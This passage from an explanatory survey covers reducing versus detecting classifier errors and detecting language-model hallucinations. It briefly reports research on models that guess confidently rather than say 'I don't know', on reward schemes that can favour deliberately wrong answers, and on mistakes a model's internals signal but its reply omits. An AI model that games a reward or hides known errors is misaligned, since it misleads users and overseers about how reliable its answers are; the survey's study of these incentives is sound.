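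| Baseline | The same network trained on the labels alone, with equal tuning | The top softmax probability of the same frozen model |
| Choice of settings | A realistically small validation set | A threshold from old labels, a fixed number of flags or an estimated error rate |
| Main measure | Test error on held-out inputs, averaged over several draws of labels | F1 for a list, AUROC for a ranking, or selective risk at a stated coverage |
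| Effect of wrong reference labels | Shifts the error rate by at most the share of wrong labels | Can make even a perfect detector look poor |
| If a method changes both the answers and the scores | Test error reported separately | AUROC reported separately, with AUGRC or AURC as a summary |

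## Pursuing both goals on one system

A team that runs a classifier for several years will probably want to reduce its errors and detect the ones that remain. It can pursue both goals in at least three ways, which differ in what the unlabelled data are used for and in how much the team has to rebuild when the classifier changes.

### A frozen model with a separate detector

The simplest arrangement keeps the classifier and the detector apart:

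1. Train the classifier *f* by whatever method gives the lowest test error, then freeze it.
2. Run *f* on a new unlabelled batch and store its answers.
3. Train a detector on the batch, for example a self-training ensemble.
4. Send the flagged answers to a person, or withhold them.

Once *f* is frozen, the unlabelled data are used only for the detector. A bad detector wastes reviewers' time, but it can't make the classifier less accurate.

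If the team replaces *f*, it has to rebuild part of the detector. Chen and colleagues' ensembles start from networks trained without reference to *f*, so the team can keep those networks. But it must repeat the self-training rounds, because the suspects and their pseudo-labels depend on where the ensemble differs from *f*. If the new *f* was also trained on extra labels, the check models must be trained on them too. Otherwise they will disagree with the new *f* on inputs that it now gets right.

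A detector can also learn from labelled examples of *f*'s mistakes. Rabanser and Papernot trained a small network to predict whether a classifier's answer was wrong, using the 512 numbers the classifier computes just before its final layer. Retraining the classifier changes what those numbers mean, so the team has to retrain the detector too. The detector also uses labelled images that could have trained the classifier. Rabanser and Papernot held back 20% of the training images for it, because a classifier makes unusually few mistakes on images it has trained on. With 10,000 labelled images and a 5% error rate, the 2,000 held-back images would contain only about 100 mistakes.

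Rabanser and Papernot also use this detector to measure how much the classifier's own confidence misses. Let *ℓ* be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, *s* be one minus the top softmax probability, and *d* be the detector's prediction. The detector's advantage is

E[(*ℓ* − *s*)²] − E[(*ℓ* − *d*)²].

On CIFAR-10 this advantage barely changed during training. On CIFAR-100 it stayed nearly flat for an ensemble of five networks but grew a good deal for an ordinary network, which suggests that a separate detector would be worth building for the ordinary network. A detector can have a large advantage over confidence scores that rank errors perfectly but are badly calibrated, so Rabanser and Papernot go too far in treating a large advantage as proof that the scores rank errors badly.

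### One model that learns to answer and to decline

*SelectiveNet* (2019), by Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv, trains one network to do both jobs. A shared body of layers feeds three small output parts, called heads. The prediction head names a category, and the selection head produces a number *g*(*x*). The network answers only if *g*(*x*) is above 0.5. The third head learns a related prediction task during training and is not needed afterwards. The developer chooses a target coverage, and training minimises

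*α* × (loss of the prediction and selection heads) + (1 − *α*) × (loss of the third head).

*Survey on Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Networks* (2023) explains that the third head keeps the network from concentrating too early on the share of training images it will answer and overfitting to them before learning good general features.

*Deep Gamblers* (2019) treats each input as a bet. For *K* categories, the network has *K* + 1 outputs that add up to 1. The first *K* are the shares of a budget that it bets on each category, and the last is the share it keeps, *p*₀. A bet on the right category pays *o* times the stake. If *p*ᵧ is the share on the true category, the loss is

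−log(*o* × *p*ᵧ + *p*₀).

Suppose that *o* is 2 and a photograph shows an impala with probability 80%, with the rest spread thinly over other species. The average loss is lowest if the network bets 60% on impala and keeps 40%. If the probability of an impala is only 60%, the best bet is 20%, and at 50% or below it is best to keep everything. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) uses these outputs to decide when to answer: the network answers if *o* times the largest bet exceeds the amount kept. It would answer when the probability is 80%, since 1.2 is more than 0.4, but decline when it is 60%, since 0.4 is less than 0.8.

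Neither method needs unlabelled data for training, but a team can use unlabelled photographs to check coverage, because counting declined inputs requires no labels. If a network trained for 80% coverage answers only 55% of the photographs from a new camera, something has changed, though the count doesn't show whether the network's answers are right. The training-consistency method of Li and colleagues also pursues both goals, and it uses unlabelled images to shape the classifier's confidence.

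Retraining a joint system updates both its answers and its decisions to decline, so no separate detector can fall out of date, but the team should still check the threshold on fresh labels. However, SelectiveNet's training depends on the chosen target coverage, so retraining it for a different target may also change its answers, whereas a team with a separate detector only has to move a threshold.

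Rabanser and Papernot tested a later joint method, self-adaptive training, which adds a "decline" category and relabels uncertain images during training. On CIFAR-100, it brought the system's flags slightly closer to perfect. An ensemble of five separately trained ordinary networks produced a larger improvement.

### Labelling the flagged inputs

The third arrangement uses the detector to decide which inputs people should label:

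1. Run the classifier on an unlabelled batch and flag the suspect answers.
2. Have people label the flagged inputs.
3. Add these labels to the training set and retrain the classifier.
4. Refit the detector to the new classifier and repeat with the next batch.

Chen and colleagues suggest this use for their method. *Detection of adrenal anomalous findings in spinal CT images* (2024) likewise proposes sending radiologists the scans that a model declines and keeping their readings for later training, but doesn't test the idea.

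The unlabelled data now serve both goals, because the detector searches them for errors and the labels added as a result help train the classifier. However, almost everything needs refitting in each cycle. The classifier changes, the check models need retraining with the new labels, and the old threshold may flag too many answers or too few.

The new labels also aren't a random sample. Suppose a classifier makes 500 errors on 10,000 inputs, and a detector flags 500 answers, of which 300 are wrong. If the team labels the flagged inputs, the error rate among them is 60%, although the test error is 5%. To track the test error, the team has to label a separate random sample and keep it out of training.

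Training on flagged inputs can also distort what the classifier learns about how common each category is. If most of the flagged photographs that it classified as hyenas actually show jackals, the new training set will contain too many jackals, and the classifier may start to misclassify real hyenas. Adding labelled photographs chosen at random, or giving the flagged ones less weight, should help. Even retraining on a representative set may not improve accuracy, since Jeon and colleagues found that the simplest kind of retraining on labelled photographs from a given camera lowered average accuracy.

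### How the goals interfere

Self-training can make errors harder to find. Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 photographs wrong, and a check model disagrees with it on 60 of those. A team then retrains the classifier on its own confident answers, including 30 of the wrong ones, and uses the same pseudo-labels to update the check model. If both models learn those labels, they will agree on all 30 errors, and the classifier will assign those wrong answers even higher probabilities. If the check model had flagged 15 of the 30 before, its recall falls from 60% to 45%. The test error could stay the same or fall, so a team that measures only test error won't notice. This argument is based on how the training works, and experiments would have to measure the size of the effect in practice.

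One precaution is to keep the classifier's answers out of the check models' training. The self-training ensembles avoid the problem within each round, because their pseudo-labels always differ from the answer suspected of being wrong.

A team can also lose a good detector by using it as the classifier. On the digits with coloured backgrounds, for example, a team would benefit from replacing the classifier with Chen and colleagues' much more accurate ensemble. But the ensemble can't disagree with its own majority answer, so it would then flag no errors, and the team would need a new detector for the ensemble's mistakes.

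The labelling cycle has a different problem because retraining may correct mainly the errors that were easy to flag. In the example with 10,000 inputs, the detector catches 300 errors and misses 200. Suppose the retrained classifier makes 250 fewer errors on the next batch, all of a kind the detector would have caught. It now makes 250 errors, of which the detector catches 50 and misses 200, so the detector's recall falls from 60% to 20%. If reviewers correct everything the detector catches, 200 errors remain both before and after retraining, so halving the test error has only reduced the reviewers' work.

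Retraining reduces that number only if it also corrects the kind of errors the detector misses. Finding examples of these takes a lot of reviewing. The 9,500 unflagged answers contain 200 errors, so a reviewer who checks 500 of these answers at random will find about ten or eleven errors.

### Do more accurate models detect their errors better?

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, tested 523 publicly available classifiers on ImageNet. They used the top softmax probability as the confidence score and measured by AUROC how well it separated each model's errors from its correct predictions. The AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.88. They then ranked the models by AUROC and by accuracy and computed the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if they are reversed. It was 0.03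 across all the models, so a model's accuracy gave almost no indication of how well its confidence score detected its errors.

Within families of similar networks, the correlation was often strong, but it could go either way.

| Family | Number of models | Correlation between accuracy and AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers with the best-performing training recipes | 31 | 0.84 |
| XCiT, trained by distillation | 28 | 0.60 |
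| EfficientNet | 50 | −0.16 |
| ResNet | 33 | −0.28 |
| XCiT, trained without distillation | 28 | −0.68 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 15 | −0.70 |

The two XCiT rows suggest that the training method can matter as much as the type of network. Galil and colleagues compared pairs of models that differed only in whether they were trained with distillation, in which one network learns to imitate the outputs of another. Distillation nearly always improved AUROC, even if the imitated network was itself bad at ranking its errors. Pre-training on a larger labelled collection tended to lower AUROC, although developers often use it to reduce errors.

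AUROC depends on which errors a model makes, so a comparison at fixed accuracy is safer, and it still shows a large difference. A less accurate model can also be more useful. EfficientNet-V2-XL has higher overall accuracy and a better AURC than ViT-B/32-SAM, a smaller vision transformer. But no threshold gives EfficientNet more than 95% accuracy on the images it answers, while the transformer exceeds 95% at every coverage below one half. A team that needs more than 95% accuracy could therefore use only the transformer, which would answer nearly half the team's images.

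But the model with the highest AUROC also had the fourth-highest accuracy of the 523, so a developer doesn't necessarily have to choose between detecting errors and reducing them. One of the best vision transformers could classify 47% of the images with 99% accuracy, or 80% with 95% accuracy.

#### Label smoothing

Comparing published models can't show what causes these differences, because the models differ in many ways at once. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained networks from scratch and changed only the amount of label smoothing. With *K* categories and a smoothing level *α*, the network trains towards a probability of 1 − *α* + *α*/*K* for the true category and *α*/*K* for each of the others.

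Label smoothing tended to lower the error rate slightly when networks answered every input, but it made their confidence less useful for finding errors. The effect appeared in two kinds of network on ImageNet and in a third that labels each pixel of a street scene. When Xia and colleagues allowed at most 1% of the accepted ImageNet answers to be wrong, the networks trained with label smoothing could answer almost none of the inputs.

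They then mixed 40,000 ordinary ImageNet pictures with 50,889 sketches of the same categories and looked at the 10% of answers in which a network was most confident. Label smoothing again improved overall accuracy, but the number of errors among the 9,088 most confident answers rose sharply.

| Smoothing level | Errors on ordinary pictures | Errors on sketches | Error rate among these answers |
|---|---|---|---|
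| None | 94 | 74 | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 174 | 296 | 5.2% |
| 0.2 | 225 | 549 | 8.5% |
| 0.3 | 258 | 647 | 10.0% |

Xia and colleagues explain this by comparing how the two kinds of training adjust a network's raw scores. Compared with ordinary training, label smoothing pushes down the raw score of the chosen category by an extra amount proportional to

*α*[1 − P(error)] − *α*/*K*.

With a smoothing level of 0.1 and 1,000 categories, this is about 0.095 for an answer with a 5% chance of being wrong and 0.040 for one with a 60% chance. Training therefore lowers confidence more for answers that are likely to be right than for those likely to be wrong, which narrows the gap in confidence between them or even reverses their order.

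The damage is partly reversible without retraining. Xia and colleagues divide an input's raw scores by their overall size and use the largest result as the confidence:

confidence = maxₖ *z*ₖ / (Σⱼ |*z*ⱼ|^*q*)^(1/*q*),

where a search on labelled validation images sets *q*. For example, raw scores of 3 and 1 give the same softmax probabilities as scores of 5 and 3. But with *q* = 2 the new confidence is 0.95 for the first pair and 0.86 for the second. This helps because, in networks trained with label smoothing, wrong answers tend to have higher raw scores than right answers with the same softmax probability. The network's answers don't change, so a team can keep the gain in accuracy and recover most of the loss in detection. Networks trained without label smoothing gain little from this step.

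Xia and colleagues suggest that label smoothing may explain why many accurate models in the 2023 study detect their errors badly, but it can't be the whole explanation. According to Galil and colleagues' list of training settings, the best vision transformers also used label smoothing of 0.1, and one of the weaker recipes used none.

#### Measuring the distance from perfect flags

Rabanser and Papernot report that larger networks come closer to flagging errors perfectly on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of 196 kinds of car. They found the same for two sizes of Gemma 3, a language model from Google, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They measured the distance from perfect flagging by excess AURC, which still depends on accuracy. Galil and colleagues illustrate this dependence with two models that give every answer the same confidence. The one with 20% accuracy has an excess AURC of 0.318,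 and the one with 80% accuracy has 0.178.

For a large test set, a random ranking gives an excess AURC of −*a* ln *a*, where *a* is the accuracy. We can use this to check how much of Gemma's improvement comes from accuracy alone.

| Questions | Model size (parameters) | Accuracy | Excess AURC | Excess AURC of a random ranking | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 billion | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.324 | 0.35 |
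| ARC-Challenge | 12 billion | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.257 | 0.35 |
| MMLU | 4 billion | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.308 | 0.35 |
| MMLU | 12 billion | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.219 | 0.37 |

The ratio hardly changes, so the larger model's lower excess AURC is about what one would expect from its higher accuracy. These figures are no evidence that its confidence separates errors from correct answers any better than the smaller model's does.

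Distribution shift weakens error detection as well as accuracy. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests, the gap between the systems' flagging and perfect flagging widened as image corruption became more severe, and also on tumour slides from a new hospital. A detector that works well on old test images is therefore likely to miss more errors at a new site.

### Choosing between better training and review

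Suppose the team with 500 errors in 10,000 inputs can afford only one improvement. Better training, perhaps using the unlabelled data, would leave 400 errors. The detector would flag 500 answers and catch 300 errors, leaving 200 if reviewers correct every error they see. Let a review cost *c* and an uncorrected error do harm *L*. The two options then cost

- 400*L* with better training, and
- 200*L* + 500*c* with the detector.

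The detector is better when 200*L* > 500*c*, which means an undetected error costs more than 2.5 times as much as a review. If a review costs £2, the error must cost more than £5. This calculation leaves out the cost of building either system. Training may be expensive, but it is a one-time cost that helps with every later batch, whereas the team pays for reviews on each batch.

A team with the resources to do both should find out which errors the training removes. The test error is 4% whichever 100 it removes, but if all 100 come from the 300 that the detector would have caught, 200 errors will remain after review, compared with 100 if they all come from the 200 that it would have missed.

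The team can also choose how many flags to review. By the reasoning behind Chow's rule, a flag is worth reviewing if its chance of being an error is greater than *c*/*L*, which is 40% at the break-even point of 2.5 reviews per error. The 500 flags average 60%, but those least likely to be errors may be well below 40%, in which case the team would do better to review fewer.

#### When reviewers make mistakes

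Suppose reviewers correct a share *r* of the 300 flagged errors and spoil a share *w* of the 200 flagged answers that were right. The number of errors left is 500 − 300*r* + 200*w*, and the detector is better than training when

(300*r* − 200*w* − 100)*L* > 500*c*.

| Flagged errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Reviews that an error must cost for the detector to be better |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 2.5 |
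| 90% | 0% | 2.9 |
| 80% | 5% | 3.8 |
| 50% | 10% | 16.7 |
| 50% | 25% | Never better |

In the last row, review leaves 400 errors, the same number as better training, so the reviews can't be worth their cost. The team should measure *r* on flagged inputs, because flagged photographs are often dark or blurred, and a reviewer who is right about 98% of all photographs may do much worse on them.

#### When nobody can act on a flag

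If there are no reviewers and the system must answer every input, unlabelled data is better used to improve the model than to detect its errors, however harmful an error is. The same is true if reviews come too late. If a false elephant alert has already opened the valve at a well, checking the photograph the next morning can't undo that, though the label may still help with retraining.

A shortage of reviewers is a less extreme case. If reviewers have time for only half the flags and pick them at random, they catch about 150 errors and leave 350. The detector is then better only if avoiding an error is worth more than five reviews. If the detector ranks its flags well, so that the 250 most suspect contain 200 errors, checking those leaves 300 errors and the threshold is again 2.5 reviews.

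The detector can still be the better choice if the system can withhold flagged answers that nobody can review. If a right answer is again worth *v* and a missing answer is worth nothing, better training is worth 9,600*v* − 400*L* and withholding the 500 flagged answers is worth 9,300*v* − 200*L*, so withholding is better when *L* is more than 1.5*v*.

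## Language models that flag their own mistakes

A camera-trap classifier picks from a fixed list of animals, so each answer is either right or wrong. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can express the same right answer in many ways, so comparing two answers word by word doesn't show whether they agree.

A long answer can also be mostly right. If biographies each make 20 statements, and each statement has an independent 98% chance of being true, about a third of the biographies will contain at least one falsehood. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) count any response that contains a falsehood as an error, though they add that it would be natural to consider how many it contains. A flag on a whole biography doesn't show the reader which statements are false.

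Language models offer one new source of evidence, because a person can ask the model whether its answer is true or how confident it is. The model's written reply is a poor guide to whether the answer is correct unless developers have trained the model to give a useful one.

### Comparing sampled answers by meaning

Researchers call plausible false statements from a language model hallucinations. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, try to detect one type, confabulations, which are both wrong and arbitrary. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains that a model confabulates when it answers without enough knowledge, and that repeated attempts at the same question can then give incompatible answers. Semantic entropy measures this inconsistency:

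1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. Group the answers that have the same meaning, using a model that judges whether one sentence implies another.
3. Calculate how widely the answers are spread over the groups.

In its simplest form, with *p*₍g₎ for the share of answers in group *g*, the measure is

semantic entropy = −Σ *p*₍g₎ ln *p*₍g₎.

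Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weights language model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. Grouped by meaning, these answers form three groups and have an entropy of ln 3, or 1.10, the highest possible for three answers. If the model had answered "3 July", "July 3rd" and "03-07", the entropy would be zero, because all three mean the same date.

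The method needs no labels and leaves the model unchanged. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, it detected errors better than measures based on the probabilities of individual tokens, and accuracy rose when the model answered only the questions with low entropy. However, the model must answer each question several times, which multiplies the computation required.

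It also misses mistakes that the model makes every time, for the same reason that check models miss shared errors. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The correct answer is 1. An even split between 2 and 3 would have an entropy of 0.69, but ten answers of 2 would have an entropy of zero, so they would look reliable.

### A detector trained on unlabelled answers

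A company that runs a chatbot collects many answers that nobody has checked. *HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024) uses such answers to train an error detector. It is probably the language-model method closest to the self-training ensembles of Chen and colleagues, because it also trains on guesses about which answers are wrong.

HaloScope relies on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. The activations at the last token of an answer form a list called an embedding, which can carry information about the whole question and answer. The method has five steps:

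1. Collect the model's answers to many questions and take the embedding of each from one of its layers.
2. Subtract the average embedding, so that each list describes how an answer differs from a typical one.
3. Find the *k* directions along which the embeddings vary most, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition.
4. Score each answer by how far it lies from the average along those directions, and guess that answers above a threshold are false.
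5. Train a small neural network to separate the answers guessed to be false from the rest, and use it to score new answers.

The score in step 4 is

*ζ*(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σⱼ *σ*ⱼ⟨*f*(*x*), *v*ⱼ⟩²,

where *f*(*x*) is the centred embedding, *v*ⱼ is the *j*-th direction and *σ*ⱼ is larger for directions along which the answers vary more. With a single direction, an answer three units from the average gets nine times the score of an answer one unit away, whichever side it is on. The reasoning is that most answers are true and lie near the centre, while false ones are unusual and lie further out.

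Step 5 resembles ordinary self-training, but the pseudo-labels are only "true" or "false". They don't supply a better answer, and the language model itself never changes. Du and colleagues found that the trained network detected errors better than the score from step 4 alone did on all four question sets.

The next table gives the AUROC, in percent, for answers from LLaMA-2-7b-chat, a small model from Meta. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigns to its own wording. Self-evaluation prompts the model to judge whether its answer is true. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) searches the activations for a direction that separates true statements from false ones, and here it uses the model's own answers.

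| Method | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | CoQA | TyDi QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 56.8 | 72.1 | 69.5 | 78.5 |
| Semantic entropy | 62.2 | 73.2 | 63.2 | 73.9 |
| Self-evaluation | 51.8 | 55.7 | 46.0 | 55.4 |
| CCS | 68.0 | 63.6 | 51.3 | 80.4 |
| HaloScope | 78.6 | 77.4 | 76.4 | 94.0 |

HaloScope has the highest AUROC on every set. Its lead over the next-best method is largest on TyDi QA (13.6 points), followed by TruthfulQA (10.6 points), whose questions invite common misconceptions. Semantic entropy does badly on TruthfulQA, possibly because a model may repeat the same misconception every time it answers. When Du and colleagues found the directions on TriviaQA and used them on TruthfulQA, the AUROC fell only to 76.3%, so the directions are not specific to one set of questions.

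A detector trained on true labels for the same TruthfulQA answers reached 81.0%, only slightly more than HaloScope's 78.6%. But Du and colleagues tested on just a quarter of the set's 817 questions, and about 200 questions are too few to measure a 2.4-point difference with any confidence. The labels are also approximate, because a program counted an answer as true if its similarity to a reference answer exceeded 0.5.

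HaloScope also uses some labels. Du and colleagues used 100 labelled answers to choose the layer, the number of directions and the threshold. On TruthfulQA that leaves only about 500 unlabelled answers, so a detector trained directly on the 100 labelled ones would be a useful baseline. The labels also matter because the unlabelled answers alone don't show that the unusual ones are false. On a subject so hard that the model is usually wrong, the unusual answers might be the true ones.

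### When the detector finds something other than errors

If the answers in a batch differ mainly in length or topic, the directions of greatest variation may reflect those differences instead of truth. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, which Anthropic published on its alignment blog in March 2026, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested how often methods of this general kind fail. The study concerns tasks too hard for people to label reliably. Unsupervised elicitation is meant to get true judgements from a model on such tasks without labels. A related approach is to train on easy labelled tasks in the hope that the result carries over to hard ones.

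CCS shows how such a method can go wrong. It records the model's activations for two versions of each statement, one followed by "yes, this is true" and the other by "no", and looks for a direction along which the two versions have clearly opposite values. Truth should produce this pattern, because a statement and its denial can't both be true. But another property may produce it more strongly, and the method can't distinguish the two without labels.

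Canavan and colleagues tested CCS, the direction of greatest variation, several prompting methods and some new combinations on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They created three difficulties.

Researchers added differences in punctuation, tense or flattery to solutions of school maths problems. These differences were unrelated to whether the solutions were right, but they lowered the methods' performance, and the most conspicuous ones lowered it most. Most methods also sorted a set of political claims by political leaning, even though the prompt asked whether the claims were true.

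The methods had to rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones, using training sets that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. They did badly even with the balanced set, partly because of features such as answer length, and often did worse with the other two. This matters for error detection because an accurate model's answers are always unbalanced. A model that is right 99% of the time makes only ten errors in 1,000 answers.

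The researchers mixed maths solutions with political opinions, which have no factual answer, so a good method should give the opinions intermediate scores. Many methods were at least as confident about the opinions as about the maths. One method, which repeatedly labels examples with the model's own earlier predictions, classified all the politically liberal answers as correct. This is similar to confirmation bias in self-training.

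Averaging many detectors, or combining easy labelled tasks with hard unlabelled ones, sometimes helped, but no method did well on all three difficulties. Canavan and colleagues did not include HaloScope, and they acknowledge that some of their data sets are artificial, particularly the mixture of maths and politics. Their results are still a good reason not to assume that success on a standard question set will carry over to tasks nobody can check. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), they warn that such failures could go unnoticed in use, because there would be no true labels to reveal them.

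### Why accuracy-only scoring rewards guessing

A language model can also flag a likely mistake by answering "I don't know". Developers usually compare models by accuracy, which gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with even a 1% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that this is a major reason why hallucinations persist after developers try to train them away. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but may still score "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains hallucinations.

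They propose adding an explicit confidence threshold *t* to each question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive exactly when *p* > *t*. This is Chow's rule with a cost of 1 − *t* for declining.

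Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both answer the same 60 correctly. The first declines to answer the other 40, while the second guesses and gets 10 right.

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Score of the model that declines | Score of the model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 60 | 62.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 60 | −20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 60 | −200 |

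The guesses are right a quarter of the time, so they pay off at a threshold of 0.2 but not at 0.5. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would make guessing worthwhile above two-thirds.)

Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated in the instructions because the best behaviour depends on it. If the penalty were hidden, a cautious model would score higher under some penalties and a bolder one under others, so the test would partly measure how well developers had guessed the penalty. They also want the rule added to established benchmarks, since developers could ignore a separate hallucination test and keep competing on accuracy.

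Their argument explains what the scoring encourages, but it doesn't measure how much guessing the scoring has caused. Comparing models before and after particular kinds of training gives more direct evidence.

### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards some outputs and training makes those outputs more likely. For maths problems, the reward is typically 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, as in an accuracy-only test.

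*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 questions from 20 data sets. Many of the questions have no definite answer, for example because they rest on a false premise or leave out necessary information. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Any definite answer to such a question is a mistake, so the main measure is recall, the share of these questions that the model declines to answer. Expressing uncertainty or pointing out what is missing counts as declining.

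The researchers made unanswerable maths and science questions by deleting everything before the final question in standard problems. They then compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced recall by 24% on average, and recall fell even in maths and science, where the reasoning models had been trained most heavily. The reasoning version of Qwen 2.5 32B was more accurate than the original on answerable problems but declined fewer unanswerable ones, often because it invented the missing information.

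Giving that model more room to reason had a similar effect. As its token limit rose from 512 to 4,096, its accuracy improved, but its recall stayed the same on one set of maths problems and fell on another. Model size made little difference to average recall, which was almost the same for Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

The researchers used the Tülu 3 checkpoints to examine each training stage separately. Training on example answers and on human preferences improved recall for most kinds of question. The final stage, reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiably correct answers, lowered it. This fits the argument about guessing well, although the evidence comes from one family of models.

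A small language model classified responses as declining or not, and it was right on 88% of a sample that people had checked. Its errors add noise, but they would have to be very unevenly distributed to explain a consistent drop in recall. A bigger limitation is that the tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to current ones. Declining unanswerable questions is also only part of error detection, since a model might reliably detect missing information but miss its own arithmetic errors.

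A system prompt (text that a developer places before the user's question) that described when to decline raised recall for both kinds of model, with little loss of precision. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that this fixes the underlying problem.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

If the reward causes part of the problem, changing it should help. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to give an answer together with a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Let *r* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. The reward is

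*r* − (*q* − *r*)².

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence scores −0.81.

Suppose the model can give an answer with probability *p* of being right. Its expected reward is

*p* − [*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²].

The expression in brackets is smallest when *q* = *p*, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The expected reward is then *p*², which grows with *p*, so the same reward that encourages calibration also encourages the model to choose the answer most likely to be right.

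Some combinations of rewards and penalties favour deliberately wrong answers. With the Brier penalty alone, an answer that has a 60% chance of being right, given with 60% confidence, scores −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence scores 0. Adding a reward of 1 for correctness raises the honest answer's average to 0.36 and removes the incentive to be wrong. If a logarithmic penalty replaces the Brier penalty, the honest answer averages 0.6 − 0.673, or about −0.07, so the deliberately wrong answer is again the better choice. Damani and colleagues show that a suitably scaled bounded penalty avoids the problem.

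They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. The table gives results on HotpotQA and averages over six other question sets. The gap is the average difference between confidence and accuracy.

| Reward in training, and source of the confidence | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | Gap | Other sets: accuracy | AUROC | Gap |
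|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No such training; stated confidence | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only; stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only; separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Correctness only; average token probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Correctness and calibration; stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

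Training on correctness alone raised accuracy on HotpotQA by 23 points, but the model's stated confidence detected errors no better than chance (AUROC 0.50). With the combined reward, the stated confidence became informative and accuracy was less than one point lower. The combined reward also did best on unfamiliar question sets, though the gap of 0.21 there is still large.

The average token probability had the highest AUROC on HotpotQA despite poor calibration, so a team that only wanted to rank answers for review could have used it without retraining anything. Joint training does not always beat a separate detector, even when both learn from labels. On maths problems, a separate classifier again ranked errors better than the jointly trained model (0.78 against 0.67). A version of the joint model that first learned from written examples of reasoning about uncertainty matched the classifier,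 but its accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without that step.

This method needs the right answers during training, but its confidence scores can later reduce errors on unlabelled questions. Suppose a model answers a question "impala" three times, with a confidence of 0.2 each time, and "kudu" twice, with a confidence of 0.7 each time. "Impala" wins a majority vote, but "kudu" wins a vote weighted by confidence, by 1.4 to 0.6. In Damani and colleagues' tests, weighted voting was more accurate than plain majority voting. Here, knowing which answers are suspect helps to find the right one because the model has already produced an alternative.

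### Unrecognised and unreported mistakes

A model may fail to flag a mistake because nothing it computes distinguishes the mistake from a right answer, in which case the mistake is unrecognised. A mistake is unreported if the model's activations, probabilities or written reasoning indicate a problem but its reply doesn't mention it. A better reward might make a model report more of its mistakes, but it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks.

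Birthdays are a clear case of missing knowledge. If someone's birthday appears nowhere in the training text and follows no pattern, a model has no way to tell the right date from the others. Kalai and colleagues connect this with errors in a general result about base models, which have only learned to imitate text. They imagine a test in which the model must say whether a statement is valid. Half the test statements are valid and the rest are random errors. The share of errors in what the model writes is then at least

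2 × (share of the test it gets wrong) − *v* − *δ*.

Here *v* is the number of valid statements divided by the number of possible errors, and *δ* measures a kind of miscalibration. This ratio is small for birthdays, and *δ* is usually small in base models. A base model that can't recognise valid statements must therefore write invalid ones. The inequality doesn't guarantee the reverse, so a model that recognises errors well may still make them.

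Even a model that has no information about a person's birthday could flag its answer as probably wrong. The warning would very likely be right but wouldn't reveal the true date, as with the dark photograph that could show any of ten species.

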